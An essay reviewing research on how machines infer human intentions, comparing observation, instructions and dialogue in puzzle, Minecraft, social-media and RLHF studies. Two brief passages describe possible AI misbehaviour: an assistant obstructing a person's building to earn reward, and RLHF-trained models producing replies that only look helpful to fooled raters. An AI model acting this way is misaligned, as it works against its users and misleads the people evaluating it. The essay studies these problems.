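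Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the full assistant with versions that had only the actions or only the instructions. They used 30 gem puzzles, and 25 problems in a simulated home where the assistant helped with jobs such as laying the table. These are the average probabilities that each version gave to the person's true goal:

| Evidence | Gem puzzles | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
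| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.63 |

In the gem puzzles, watching alone was hardly better than blind guessing, which would give 0.25. A hundred people who saw both the actions and the instruction averaged 0.67. The instruction helped more than the actions did, but people also needed the actions to interpret it. When a player asks for a red key and there are three, her position may show which one she means. In the simulated home, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives. The assistant can infer that it should bring three of each, and asking how many would only irritate the person.

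The score of 0.31 is weak evidence that observation fails in general. The researchers designed the puzzles to vary how much the actions and the words revealed, and the assistant had to guess before the player reached a gem. If it had waited, it would have seen which gem she took, but she would no longer have needed help. The instruction was valuable because it arrived in time. That is a good practical reason to use language, but it does not mean the goal is unknowable without it.

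An assistant can also be useful without knowing the goal. The version given only the instruction was often unsure which gem the player wanted, yet 90 per cent of the keys and doors it chose were correct. The version that only observed the player's actions scored 43 per cent, but a choice counted as correct only if it fitted the instruction, which that version had not received. In another puzzle, the player asked the assistant to unlock a red door when there were two. The assistant chose the one that led to both the blue gem and the green gem, so it did not need to know which gem she wanted.

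The assistant could not ask her anything, so the experiment by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compares observation alone with observation plus a one-way instruction. It does not show how much a real exchange would add. They suggest adding questions in later work, since people ask them when they are confused.

### Machines that ask

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared dialogue with written descriptions of preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Depending on the version, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up difficult cases for people to judge. Other participants instead wrote a short paragraph about their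 preferences or, for the articles, labelled examples. GPT-4 then used what each person had provided to predict their answers to new cases.

Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's questions often led to more accurate predictions than people's own paragraphs or labels, and that people found answering the questions no more effort. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each method and subject. Someone who writes that they like articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or may want to improve their serve. They may not notice that the reader doesn't know which, and a single question would clear this up.

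Li and colleagues measured how much the predictions improved with each minute of a person's time, so their main result is about efficiency. A careful writer with an hour might have covered everything the questions brought out. But participants also said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of, and nobody can write those down, however long they have. This comes closer to showing that dialogue is necessary. It also raises the dialogical anthropologists' doubt about whether the person had a preference before being asked. Since the test was whether GPT-4 could predict further answers, it would not detect people who were mistaken about what they wanted.

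Newer models may well ask better questions than GPT-4, which is now old, but Li and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to ask. A model given only a task must first detect that it is missing information.

Suppose someone asks a language model to repair a program and reports only that "the dates are wrong in the export". They may not realise that the model can't determine from this whether the day or the month should come first, and the model may choose one order without identifying this as a guess. If the report had stated the order, the model would not have needed to ask about it.

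The model might also find the answer without asking, by looking at how the rest of the program writes dates. If the program uses both formats and nothing else on record favours either, only the user can decide, and dialogue is close to necessary. The model could still pick a format, deliver the work and wait to see whether the user complains, but that would also be an exchange, and a slower and more annoying one.

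## Whether people can say what they intend

A model can settle a question about date formats by asking, because the user knows which format she wants and has no reason to hide it. Step 3 of the argument claims that only dialogue gives access to what an act means to the agent. For that to be true, people must similarly know what they intend and be willing to say so, and the listener must have some reason to believe them. Some of the best reasons to doubt this come from anthropology.

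### Opaque minds

In several Pacific societies, people say, or imply by how they behave, that nobody can know what goes on in another person's mind. In 2008, the anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey suggested that these people hold a "doctrine of the opacity of other minds", and that it affects how they deal with one another. The linguistic anthropologist Alessandro Duranti discusses this hypothesis in his book *The Anthropology of Intentions*. The hypothesis is awkward for anyone who argues on anthropological grounds that dialogue reveals intentions, because some of the people anthropologists have talked to would apparently disagree that it does.

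In one of the best-known cases, Duranti (2014) uses data from 1978 and 1979 to describe Samoan ways of interpreting people as "non- or even anti-introspective", because Samoans tend to understand an action by its social effects. If a man fails to bring food he owed to a feast, his neighbours may care much more about the offence to the guests than about whether he forgot.

Michelle Rosaldo had criticised philosophers of language on similar grounds in a 1982 essay about the Ilongot, a people of the northern Philippines. Philosophers often used the promise, in which a speaker sincerely expresses an inner intention, as a model of how speech works. Rosaldo thought this model reflected Western ideas about the self. She argued that the Ilongot had no close equivalent of the promise and thought of speech mainly in terms of commands, which depend on who is speaking to whom.

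People who say that nobody can know another person's mind do not seem to live by it. Taken literally, the statement would make asking as hopeless as watching, since a listener could never tell whether a speaker's words matched her thoughts. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, discuss Rumsey's work with the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea. In legal disputes, Ku Waru speakers almost never attribute a specific thought to anyone, and argue that only God can know why a person committed an offence. Yet Rumsey found that they work out one another's intentions in daily life as much as people do elsewhere.

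Ku Waru parents and young children mention particular beliefs and desires much less often than North American parents and children, but are much more likely to mention lying. Rumsey concluded that people appeal to the opacity of minds to remind each other not to trust what someone says about his motives. If he is right, the doctrine of opacity is a stronger argument against relying on dialogue to learn people's intentions than against relying on observation.

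Storytellers in a society with such a doctrine can also describe thoughts. *Think Twice*, a conference abstract about the Korowai of West Papua, quotes a story in which a girl thinks that she doesn't want to marry the older brother and badly wants to marry Muxalé. The Korowai words for her thinking refer to her intestines and gall.

In other places, the doctrine may be closer to a rule of manners. *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (McNamara, Willard and colleagues, 2019) reports that people on Yasawa Island in Fiji regard thoughts as private and improper to discuss. Someone who follows this rule can still have a good idea of what her neighbours intend. But a machine that learned by asking might offend her, and one that announced its guesses about her neighbours might offend her more.

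### Intention and blame

People might also talk little about intentions because intentions matter less to them when they judge an act. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and two were Western communities, Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa. Each participant heard four short stories that together covered hitting someone, taking a bag, poisoning a well and eating forbidden food. In some stories the person acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others the act was an accident or the person had a reason not to do it.

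Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment and what others would think of him. Across all ten societies, intention or motive made the odds of a judgement one point more severe on a five-point scale about five times higher. The effect was largest in the two Western communities and was not significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa. It also varied with the offence, multiplying the odds by 20 for theft but only 1.5 for forbidden food.

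Even on Yasawa, people excused a man who hit someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Barrett and colleagues therefore accepted that reasons for acting play some part in moral judgement in all ten societies, though they rejected the idea that people everywhere give intentions much the same weight. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* objects that the study gave too little ethnographic detail to interpret the answers, and that such detail would have cast doubt on whether the numbers were comparable at all.

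To separate bad intentions from bad results, McNamara and colleagues asked people to judge accidents, in which someone does harm without meaning to, and failed attempts, in which someone means to do harm but does none. They recruited 151 Yasawans, 219 Fijians of Indian descent and 561 North Americans. Like the Yasawans, the Indo-Fijians put great value on family and community, but they have no rule against discussing other people's minds.

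On a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good, Indo-Fijians rated failed attempts 0.85 points worse than accidents, and North Americans rated them 0.50 points worse. Yasawans rated them 0.20 points better, a small difference that was only just significant. Yasawans still thought deliberate harm was worse than accidental harm, so they were not ignoring intentions.

In a second experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students first listed either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them. After listing thoughts, Yasawans judged failed attempts 0.76 points worse than after listing actions, and nearly one point more deserving of punishment. The Canadians' judgements hardly changed. Yasawans gave intentions more weight after only a few minutes of thinking about thoughts, so they evidently had no trouble understanding intentions.

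These experiments show how much people care about an intention that a story has already described, not whether they could discover one. But one detail does bear on discovery. When McNamara and colleagues asked whether the accidents had happened on purpose, the Yasawans' average answer was almost exactly halfway between "on purpose" and "by accident". The researchers suggest that people there may be reluctant to believe in pure accidents. If so, a Yasawan who truthfully told his neighbours that he hadn't meant to do something might not be believed.

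People everywhere also disregard intentions for some offences. An American driver who didn't notice the speed limit is still fined. Astuti and Bloch (2015) found in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. But the same people understand the role of intention in other offences, and even with incest they can separate blame from the disaster. Barrett and Saxe argue that such differences between situations explain much of the apparent difference between peoples. For example, someone who depends on a single well may think it reckless to put anything in it, and so may not excuse a man who thought the powder he added was harmless.

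### Mistaken reasons

People who are willing to talk about their intentions may still get them wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. People are sometimes unaware of what influenced them or of their own response. They may also be aware of both but not realise that the first affected the second.

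Suppose a woman buys a bottle of French wine in a shop that is playing French songs. She heard the music and knows what she bought. If someone asks why she chose that bottle, she says it will go well with fish, but she would have bought a German one if the shop had been playing German songs. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions using general ideas about what makes people do things. The University of Colorado lecture notes *Telling More Than You Can Know* compare this to playing a video game, where the player sees the results but not what is going on inside the machine.

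Nisbett and Wilson treated the similarity between people's explanations of their own behaviour and observers' explanations of it as evidence that people have no special access to their own minds. If this were true of intentions, dialogue would have little to offer. A learner that asked a woman for her reason would get only her theory about herself, and a friend who knew her tastes could have supplied the same theory without asking her.

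*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the comparison is confounded, because the woman and her friend would also agree if the woman knew her own mind and the friend guessed well. It also argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own data could reflect demand characteristics, the features of an experiment that hint at the answers the experimenter expects. Other critics reanalysed one of Nisbett's experiments and found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. They recommended finding out when people have such access instead of arguing about whether they have it.

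### Jam, tea and faces

People can also give reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The photographs showed young women whom an independent group had judged equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. The experimenters then asked participants about their choice, but sometimes secretly swapped the photographs first, so that participants explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

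Participants often failed to notice the swap and gave reasons anyway. The researchers called this "choice blindness". According to the British Psychological Society, participants' explanations of the swapped choices were as emotional, detailed and confident as their explanations of the choices that had not been swapped. Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled out that participants had noticed the swap but been afraid to mention it.

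Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. Shoppers chose between two jams by taste or two teas by smell. The researchers then switched the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the two samples were very different, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

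This is worrying if, like Wallis, we expect people to correct a machine's wrong guesses. The researchers in effect gave shoppers a false record of their choices, and most of the time they didn't object. Suppose an online grocer mixes up two customers' orders and asks one customer what she liked about the grapefruit jam. If she replies that she enjoys something less sweet in the morning, her answer will seem to confirm the mistake, as the second button press did on the photocopier.

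However, the researchers had carefully deceived people about choices that hardly mattered to them. A man who chose a flat by the sea would probably notice if the agent gave him the keys to one above a railway station. We therefore can't infer from the detection rates for jam how often people would correct a machine about their important plans, but the rates do show that failing to object is weak evidence that the machine was right.

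### Causes and purposes

The woman who bought the French wine may have been wrong about what made her choose it, but she knew that she was buying wine to drink with dinner. The music was a cause of her choice, not her purpose. Anscombe's claim about knowledge without observation concerned actions and purposes, so mistakes about hidden influences do not refute it.

A learner's task determines which of these it needs. To predict how much French wine the shop will sell next week, it needs data on the music and can do without what customers say. Helping the woman with her dinner requires information about the fish. If told that she was buying the wine because of a song, she would reject the description, so under the working definition the song would not be part of her intention, even if it had changed her choice.

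But suppose she had no plans for dinner and thought of the fish only when someone asked. Then her answer describes a purpose she did not have at the time, even though she gives it sincerely and in the same words. As with Larry's trip to the barber, her other behaviour would help distinguish the two cases. If she had already bought a piece of cod, her answer is probably true.

Choice blindness shows how easily people can think of reasons afterwards. The shoppers named attractions of a jam they had turned down a minute earlier, so those attractions could not have been their reasons. But they made this mistake after choosing. If someone had asked them which jar they were reaching for as they did so, they would presumably have pointed to the right one. A learner should therefore ask early and about the action itself, and put less trust in later explanations.

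### Lies and leading questions

Even someone who knows what she intends may not want to say. A lodger who plans to leave without paying will not tell the landlady. The Ku Waru are right to be careful about testimony in legal disputes, since the people whose intentions matter most to others often have the most to gain from hiding them. People also hide their intentions out of kindness. A host who is about to go to bed may tell his guests there is no hurry when they ask if they are keeping him up.

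People's answers also depend on who is asking. If her manager asks, an employee will probably say she intends to stay next year even if she has an interview elsewhere, but she may speak more freely to a colleague. A machine that her employer owns is in the manager's position, however friendly its questions are, and she would have to be sure where her answers went before she told it the truth.

The wording of a question can make the answer almost useless to a learner. As an example with invented figures, suppose a doctor prescribes tablets and says, "You'll take these every day, won't you?" Of the patients who intend to take them, 95 per cent say yes, but so do 76 per cent of those who have already decided not to. A yes then multiplies the odds that the patient intends to take them by 0.95/0.76, or 1.25. If the doctor instead remarks that some people decide against the tablets and asks what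 the patient plans to do, perhaps 90 per cent of the willing patients say they will take them and only 30 per cent of the others do. That answer multiplies the odds by three.

The doctor could also check whether the patient collected the tablets. If he did not, she still would not know why, as he may have forgotten. But unlike his answer, whether he collected them does not depend much on his wish to please her.

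Earlier questions can affect later answers too. In McNamara and colleagues' second experiment, questions about God's wishes changed how Yasawans judged a story that had nothing to do with God. They were judging someone else, not describing their own plans, so this is only indirect evidence about statements of intention. But a machine that interviews someone for half an hour may need to account for how its first few questions affected the last answer. The Canadians' answers hardly changed, so a set of questions that works well in one place could distort answers in another.

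### Deciding by answering

Someone whose friend asks, "Are you coming on Friday?" may decide only as she answers, "Yes, I'll be there." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that people use words to do things as well as to describe them, and gives promising as an example. By answering, she may be making both a plan and a promise. Her friend now knows what she intends, even if she had no such intention before he asked.

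What people say does not always establish what they intend. A man can promise to help a colleague move house while planning to claim that morning that his back hurts. He is obliged to help, because his colleague is entitled to rely on him, but he does not intend to. Other people mean what they say for only a moment. Someone who announces on 1 January that he is going to learn Portuguese may have made a commitment of the kind Bratman described, or may only have expressed a wish. If he still hasn't opened a book in March, it was more likely a wish.

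A machine can often help someone equally well whether its question uncovered his plan or created it. If a man standing at the fridge decides to make an omelette because his smart glasses asked what he was making, they can still remind him about the eggs. Dialogical anthropologists would not find this strange. The danger is that the machine may steer him. If it asks whether he is making an omelette, he may agree because that is easier than thinking of something else. If it always suggests omelettes and he keeps agreeing, it will seem to be getting better at inferring his intentions.

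Questions about past intentions are different, because an answer cannot create an intention the person did not have at the time. Suppose a student takes a bicycle from outside the library, and a week later the police find him with it and ask whether he meant to bring it back. He may decide at that moment to return it, feel sorry, and persuade himself that he had only borrowed it. If he has repainted the frame, the paint is better evidence than his answer of what he intended, although the question may still have done some good.

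### What is left of the third step

An honest person who is in the middle of doing something, or has a definite plan, can usually say what she is doing or plans to do, and none of this evidence gives much reason to doubt her. Offering her a description of what she is doing is the most direct way to find out whether she would accept it. But she may accept a wrong description because she is being polite, because she stands to gain from the mistake, or because, like the shoppers, she hasn't noticed the mistake.

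"Gives access" is therefore too strong if it means that an answer lets the listener see the intention itself. The answer is evidence, often the best available, and its value depends on what the listener asked, when he asked it, and what the speaker expects him to do with the answer. To judge how good the evidence is, the listener usually has to look at what the speaker does as well. A landlady who wants to know whether her lodger is leaving should ask him, but she should also notice whether he has packed. The need to look at behaviour as well is another reason to drop "only" from step 3.

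## What the limits mean for models that learn human goals

A railway company can use ticket sales from earlier Mondays to predict how many people will catch the 8.15 on Monday. But if it cancels the train, a machine helping the passengers needs information about why they were travelling, just as the shop's staff needed to know what the woman was making when they had run out of flour.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict what people will do given their preferences, from inverse models, which infer people's needs and desires from what they do. Engineers can also predict behaviour directly from earlier behaviour, without modelling preferences. Many systems that recommend products or posts work roughly like this, and it is easy to mistake their predictions for knowledge of what people want.

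### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) illustrates the mistake with an imaginary pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. The milk never runs out. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and had limited himself by buying only a few small bags. He eats whatever Doritos are in the house, so the pantry gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, and he eats those too. Although the pantry predicts his eating very well, he would be glad to get rid of it.

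They call this an inversion problem. The designers care about a mental state that the data do not record, so the learner has to infer it from behaviour. They compare the task to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure only how long an echo takes to return, and the crew need to know the speed of sound in water to turn that time into a distance. At 1,500 metres per second, an echo that returns after two seconds comes from an object 1,500 metres away. Someone who used the speed of sound in air would put the object at about 340 metres, and more echoes would not correct the mistake. Similarly, to infer people's wishes from their behaviour, the learner needs a theory of how wishes lead to actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann called the planner.

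The pantry could also have used better evidence. Buying small bags was behaviour too, and a learner that gave the shopping as much weight as the eating might have inferred the compromise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan recommend comparing several kinds of behaviour, because people do some things more automatically than others. On a social media site, for example, clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end.

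They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose with more deliberation. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, because nothing in the owner's behaviour shows that his choices when shopping should count for more than his choices when eating. Most people would probably favour the choices he makes when shopping, but someone who had starved himself for years might be better off with the large bags.

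Inversion problems also affect machines that learn from experts. Developers usually train X-ray-reading programs on radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely have a better record of what was wrong with the patient. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite evidence that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicts their diagnoses perfectly will reproduce the errors they make when tired. Kleinberg and Mullainathan add that, as far as they know, developers do not usually record how long the radiologist had been working. Asking the radiologist for her opinion at the end of her shift would not help much either, so it would be better to ask her again in the morning.

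They suggest asking a small sample of people what they want, then using the answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour. If 50-year-olds say they regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes mostly do not, the pantry can order differently for each group. This takes much less work than asking every customer. It still relies on dialogue, but not with the pantry's owner, so a 50-year-old buying crisps for his daughter's party will get the wrong order.

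### Clicks and answers

Social media companies have the same problem on a huge scale, and researchers can measure it by asking users about the posts they see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets mainly by how likely each user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for at least two minutes. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants read both sets in random order, without being told which was which, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

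The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings varied among the most recent tweets. A positive number means the algorithm's selection scored higher.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
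| Reader's own view of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |

Twitter's algorithm did slightly better than a plain list of recent tweets at giving people what they said they wanted, but worse on political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Someone who judged it only by that behaviour would have missed users' dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

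Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had said about them and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before, since people were apparently happy to see them. An earlier study of Facebook found that ranking by stated preferences showed people more posts by friends of other races or religions, so asking people what they want can widen or narrow what they see.

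The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Answering questions about 20 tweets may have tired them. Each ranking also drew on only those 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A site with millions to choose from might have found polite tweets from the other political side that participants would have welcomed.

Later work has found a similar gap by other methods. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 users of X who filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The feed algorithm was more likely to select posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to engage more with posts they disagree with. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants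 chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the resulting order of posts did not correlate with the order based on engagement.

These studies compare people's behaviour with their answers, which could also be wrong. People may say they want serious news because it sounds better than admitting they enjoy an argument. *Qualitative humanities research is crucial to AI* (Bartolo and Thomas, 2022) mentions a paper by Netflix employees that credited recommendations with influencing about 80 per cent of hours streamed. In a separate survey, fewer than one in five adults said they relied mainly on Netflix's recommendations to choose films. The two figures measure different things, but some viewers probably underestimate how much the recommendations affect them, even though they would still know whether they had wanted to watch a comedy.

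### A game with a shared payoff

The researchers added the step of asking users about tweets, because a system that only predicts engagement gains nothing from asking. In the assistance game that Russell favours, the machine has its own incentive to ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) formally defines the game. In its version, the human and the robot see each other's actions and receive a shared payoff at each step.

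Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to correct two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that copied a person's reward function would seek coffee for itself in the morning, when it should be helping the person get coffee. This is easy to fix by defining the robot's reward as the reward the person receives. Second, the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible will not show the robot where she keeps the spare beans, and the robot will have no chance to ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

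In one of their examples, a woman can make two items in any combination of paperclips and staples. The robot sees what she makes, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, and the robot knows only that the two values add up to 1. If she acts as though she were alone, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot will conclude that she prefers paperclips, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1.00, which is 0.04 less, but the robot will infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

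"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game in which a person and a robot share the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what that reward is. The paper proves that acting as if alone is generally not the person's best policy, even when the robot expects it. The person needs no extra reward for teaching, nor the robot for learning, because each gains from the other's success. For the same reason, a robot that plays the game well will ask a question if the answer would raise its expected reward by more than asking would lower it.

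### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a woman leaves a sealed parcel on the hall table, and a machine that runs her errands has to decide where to send it. From her recent behaviour, it is 80 per cent sure that she intends the parcel for her sister. Otherwise it is for her solicitor. Sending it to the right person is worth 10 to her, sending it to the wrong one is worth −40, and leaving it on the table is worth 0. If the machine sends it to her sister at once, the average result is

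0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0

which is no better than leaving it there. Asking her costs 2, because it interrupts her. If her answer is certain to be right, the machine will always send the parcel to the right person, so asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

Now suppose she answers without looking up from her work, and is right only 90 per cent of the time. She says "my sister" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. That answer is right in 0.72 of all cases and wrong in 0.02, so acting on it contributes 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 6.4. If she says "my solicitor", the machine should leave the parcel where it is, because that answer is right in 0.18 of all cases and wrong in 0.08, and acting on it would contribute 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4. After subtracting 2 for asking, the question is worth 6.4 − 2 = 4.4.

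| What the machine does | Average worth |
|---|---|
| Leaves the parcel on the table | 0 |
| Sends it to her sister at once | 0 |
| Asks, and her answer is certain to be right | 8 |
| Asks, her answer is 90 per cent reliable, and it acts only on "my sister" | 4.4 |
| Asks, her answer is 90 per cent reliable, and it does whatever she says | 3 |

After hearing "my solicitor", the machine could do better still by asking again. If her mistakes are independent, this raises the average from 4.4 to about 5.2. But if she has confused this parcel with another, she will give the same wrong answer twice, and the machine would do better to ask what is in the parcel.

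The machine should not always ask. If the answer is perfectly reliable, asking is worth 8 however sure the machine is to begin with, and acting at once is worth more only if the machine is over 96 per cent sure. How bad a mistake would be matters just as much. If she could easily get the parcel back, so that sending it to the wrong person was worth −1 instead of −40, sending it to her sister at once would be worth 7.8, while asking a question with a 90 per cent reliable answer would be worth only 6.9. Wallis's method of guessing and being corrected works well in this situation. If she were asleep and waking her were worth −12, the machine should leave the parcel until breakfast.

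All of this depends on the machine having the right model of her. Suppose her answers are right only 70 per cent of the time, but the machine treats them as always right. It will ask, do whatever she says, and get an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 − 2 = −7. It would do better to ignore the parcel. A machine that uses the correct figure can still average 1.2 by acting only when she answers "my sister". So an assistance game gives a machine a reason to ask, but it does not supply the assumptions about people that the machine needs to interpret the answer.

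### Building a house together

For several years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to calculate the best strategies, which also let them drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In their larger games, the human's best strategy involved teaching, and the robot did better because it recognised that the human was teaching.

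*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the video game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

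A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for its own blocks, it did a little more, but they warned that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Their solution was to train a network to predict both the plan of the house and the person's next actions, and to use these predictions to search for helpful moves.

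In tests on 1,000 houses, a simulated person working alone placed or removed 245 blocks on average and completed 90 per cent of the house. With this assistant, it needed only 179 and completed about 93 per cent. With an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, it needed 241.

In a further test, real people built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the one that imitated an expert and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone.

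The assistant could not ask questions in words. But in one case it built the walls too high, the person removed a single block, and the assistant removed the rest of that row. The wall was a guess that the person could see and correct, like the shirts that the husband ironed for a trip his wife was not taking. Whether this counts as dialogue depends on how strictly one interprets "ask". Wrong guesses are also easy to undo in Minecraft, while a real wall built to the wrong height would be much harder to fix.

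*AssistanceZero* also shows how hard it is to model people accurately. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models. Two chose nearly the best actions for their goal, as many theories of inverse reinforcement learning assume people do. These two finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent, and they predicted real people's actions badly. Models that only imitated recordings of people made much better predictions, but their small mistakes accumulated. After 20 minutes they had built at most 71 per cent of the house, compared with 95 per cent for real people. The most successful models combined imitation with planning. However, the recordings came from just five people, all building houses from a plan they could see.

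That last condition makes Minecraft an easy case. The player always knows what the finished house should look like, while people who want help with a real project often have only part of a plan. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way, with another language model playing a person who has a written description of a task. This partner could always answer a clarifying question from its description, so it would not teach the assistant how to help someone who makes up her mind while answering.

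Researchers are also still improving inference from observation alone. *MindZero* (2026) describes a method that infers what a person currently believes and wants from everything the person has done so far, and uses the resulting probabilities to offer help before anyone requests it. Better inference should reduce the number of questions a machine needs to ask. In the parcel example, a machine that could raise its confidence from 80 to 97 per cent by watching would no longer need to interrupt.

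### Learning from comparisons

Developers train most language-model assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the simulated backflip and ChatGPT. Raters choose between replies, and a model learns from their choices to score each reply. It usually uses the same logistic rule as in the coffee example, so if 73 per cent of raters prefer reply A to reply B, A's score is higher by 1. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, because the model infers a reward function (the scores) from behaviour (the choices). Raters' choices have an advantage over clicks, because raters are at least trying to say which reply is better. But the developers choose the question, and the model cannot ask a rater what she meant.

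The method can also teach a machine not to ask. Suppose 100 raters judge the machine that had to send the parcel, and each rater knows where her own parcel should go. Asking first is worth 8 to every rater. For 80 of them the parcel should go to the sister, so they prefer a machine that sends it there at once, which is worth 10 to them. For the other 20, sending it there is worth −40, so they prefer a machine that asks. Each comparison counts once, however much depends on it, so sending the parcel at once wins by 80 votes to 20 and the model gives it the higher score, although it is worth 0 on average and asking is worth 8.

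Laidlaw and colleagues make a related criticism, that training a model to produce single replies that people rate highly discourages it from asking for clarification or expressing doubt. They add that raters can be fooled, so the method may reward replies that only look helpful. Developers can reduce the bias against questions by having raters judge whole conversations, in which a good question leads to a better result, but raters will still reward a wrong result if they cannot tell that it is wrong.

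Some critics think that preferences are the wrong target even if a machine could learn them perfectly. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on the gem puzzles, made this case with other colleagues in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that they object to the common assumption that preferences are concrete forms of people's values, and that a machine that satisfies the preferences will therefore respect the values. Preferences can be superficial or fleeting, and they belong to individuals, while many machines serve groups. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather build machines as tools for particular purposes, with standards suited to each.

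Li adds that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, a point she takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she doesn't want to go to university. A machine that learned this from her behaviour and answers would be right about what she currently prefers, but it might serve her badly by never mentioning evening classes.

A defender of preferences could reasonably reply that the right target is what the woman would prefer if she knew more, and that she would then prefer to hear about the classes. But a machine can observe or ask about her actual preferences, while it would have to estimate these informed ones. Using them also makes the choice of target look more like a decision about how to treat her than a discovery about her.

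Changing the target does not remove the need to learn intentions. A machine that drafts wills should follow the law on witnesses whether or not the client cares about it, which fits Zhi-Xuan's proposal. But no standard for drafting wills determines who should get the house. The client has to decide that, and a sensible solicitor would ask even if the client had spent every Sunday for 20 years with the same niece.

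### The price of asking

Developers can easily count how often an agent asks its user a question, but the count doesn't show whether the agent asked when it needed to. Two agents could each do 100 tasks, ten of them ambiguous, and each ask ten questions. One might ask about the ten ambiguous tasks, while the other asks about ten clear tasks and guesses on the ambiguous ones. A useful study would have to record which tasks were ambiguous and what happened when the agent went ahead without asking. It could also record how often users interrupted, but people can fail to notice that a jam they chose has been swapped for another, so they may also fail to notice that an agent has misunderstood them.

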